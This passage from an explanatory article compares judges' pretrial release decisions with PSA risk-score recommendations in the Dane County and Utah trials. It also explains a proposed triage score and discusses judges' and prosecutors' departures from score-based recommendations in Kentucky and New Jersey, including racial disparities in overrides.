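$$\text{Change in error rate} = (b_{\text{PSA}} - b_{\text{no PSA}}) - (g_{\text{PSA}} - g_{\text{no PSA}})$$

In the first-year counts, $b$ was 23.3 percent with the PSA and 23.1 percent without it, and $g$ was 51.1 percent with it and 51.6 percent without it. The error rate was therefore less than one percentage point higher with the PSA, which is no real difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new crimes or new violence.

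The researchers also estimated how the county would have done if it had automatically followed the PSA-based recommendations. No defendants went through such a system, so they could only calculate a range for its error rate. For missed court dates and new violence, that range still showed that the recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge. Their main error was recommending cash bail for defendants who did not need it.

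This result reflects worse on the county's recommendation rules than on the PSA's points. The error rate counts an unnecessary bail order and a missed court date equally. Since most defendants come to court, a strict rule does badly by that measure. Dane County's rules recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while the judge set it in a quarter. The county could have made its rules more lenient without changing how the PSA ranks defendants.

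A large language model also did worse than the judge. Language models have improved greatly since that analysis appeared in October 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Like the PSA, a newer model would still be at a disadvantage if the judge knew something about the defendant that wasn't in the records.

### The Utah trial and the triage score

The same research program ran a trial in four Utah counties. Judges there used a file to make the first decision about release, with no hearing and no lawyers. Imai and colleagues analyzed 9,855 cases, again counting only each person's first arrest. A defendant assigned to the PSA group stayed in it after any later arrest.

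The PSA's recommendations were stricter than the judge's decisions in Dane County but far more lenient than judges' decisions in Utah. When Utah judges did not see the PSA, they set cash bail against its recommendation of release on recognizance in 52.7 percent of all cases. When they saw it, that figure fell to 46.1 percent. The overall share of defendants released on recognizance rose from about 18 to 24 percent, a change too large to attribute to chance.

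More lenient decisions did not clearly lead to more crime. About 16 percent of defendants without the PSA and 17 percent with it had new criminal activity within two years, based on combining the published rates for each type of decision. Chance could explain that difference. The same PSA formula moved Utah judges toward release and Dane County's judge toward cash bail for high-scoring defendants. A score's effect on defendants depends on how strict judges already are and on the local rules that turn the score into a recommendation.

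The Utah data also led the researchers to question whether courts should rely on risk at all. A risk score estimates what a defendant would do if released without conditions, but a judge needs to know how much bail or jail would change that. Imai and colleagues propose a triage score, which considers what would happen under each decision. They sort defendants into four groups:

| Group | Arrested again if released on recognizance? | Arrested again with cash bail? |
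|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

Cash bail prevents a new arrest only in the preventable group. In the backlash group it causes one, perhaps because the defendant lost a job while in jail. A risk score puts the preventable and hopeless groups together because both would be arrested again after release, even though bail doesn't prevent new arrests in the hopeless group.

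Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to, because each defendant gets only one decision. Suppose that 40 of every 100 similar defendants would be arrested again if released, and 30 would be if given cash bail. Those rates could come from 10 preventable defendants and no backlash defendants, or from 20 preventable and 10 backlash defendants, and no amount of arrest data would show which is the case.

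The researchers get around this by limiting how the people who use the method can value outcomes. The value of a decision is the sum of two parts, one for what happens and one for what would have happened otherwise:

$$\text{Value of decision } d = u(d, \text{actual outcome}) + \tilde{u}(d', \text{outcome under the alternative } d')$$

The second part can represent regret, for example over having set bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Because the parts are only added together, the average value depends only on the separate arrest rates, 40 and 30 percent in the example, and not on how the four groups overlap.

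Those rates have to be estimated. Judges set bail for people who seem risky, so a simple comparison would make bail look as if it caused crime. The researchers instead compared similar defendants, using the files the judges saw, which included officers' written accounts of each arrest. They used an open language model to turn those accounts into data. The estimates could be wrong if a judge knew something that was not in the file.

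Imai and colleagues report that judging decisions by triage rather than by risk alone leads to substantially different conclusions about which policies are best, but they have not built a triage score for courts to use. In New Jersey, such a score would help courts assess whether meeting with Pretrial Services every other week would prevent anything, which an NCA score of 5 cannot show. It would be harder to explain than nine factors and a points table. Someone would also have to assign numbers to regret, though publishing those numbers would let the public debate them.

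### When judges depart from the score

Both trials measured decisions over a few years at most, and evidence from Kentucky suggests that early effects may not last. Imai and colleagues list two Kentucky studies among those that use ordinary court records instead of random assignment. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score. In 2018 she reported that judges changed how they set bail at first but later drifted back toward their old habits. The law came before Kentucky switched to the PSA, but there is no obvious reason judges would follow one points score longer than another.

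Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. In 2019 the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode that default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

Such departures can create a racial gap even when the formula has none. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants have the same score and the same recommendation to release. If judges override the recommendation for 30 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones, Black defendants are one and a half times as likely to face stricter treatment. Anyone who checked the points would find no mistake, because the gap arose after the scoring.

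Requiring judges to follow the score more strictly would close that gap, but it would also keep them from correcting for facts the score leaves out. That would have been a bad tradeoff in Dane County, where following the recommendations alone would have led to more errors than the judge made. It might have been a better one in Utah, where judges set cash bail for most of the people the rules would have released.

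In New Jersey, prosecutors account for many of the departures from the DMF's recommendations at first appearance. Anderson and colleagues found that in more than a third of these cases, the prosecutor had asked for detention against the recommendation. In about another third, the prosecutor had not asked for detention although the DMF recommended against release. In most of the rest, the DMF recommended release on recognizance but the defendant received monitoring. Judges in 2017 could not attach conditions, such as staying away from the victim, to release on recognizance, so some may have ordered monitoring only to impose such a condition. The courts changed this rule in 2018.

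The match rate also varied by county, from about 50 to 80 percent in nearly all of them. Differences in crimes and defendants may explain some of that variation, but the county itself may matter too, as it may for summonses. Anderson and colleagues left the analysis by race to later work. Because New Jersey's recommendations follow written rules, researchers with the case records could calculate the recommendation each defendant should have received. They could then check whether prosecutors and judges depart from it more often for Black defendants, as judges did in Kentucky.
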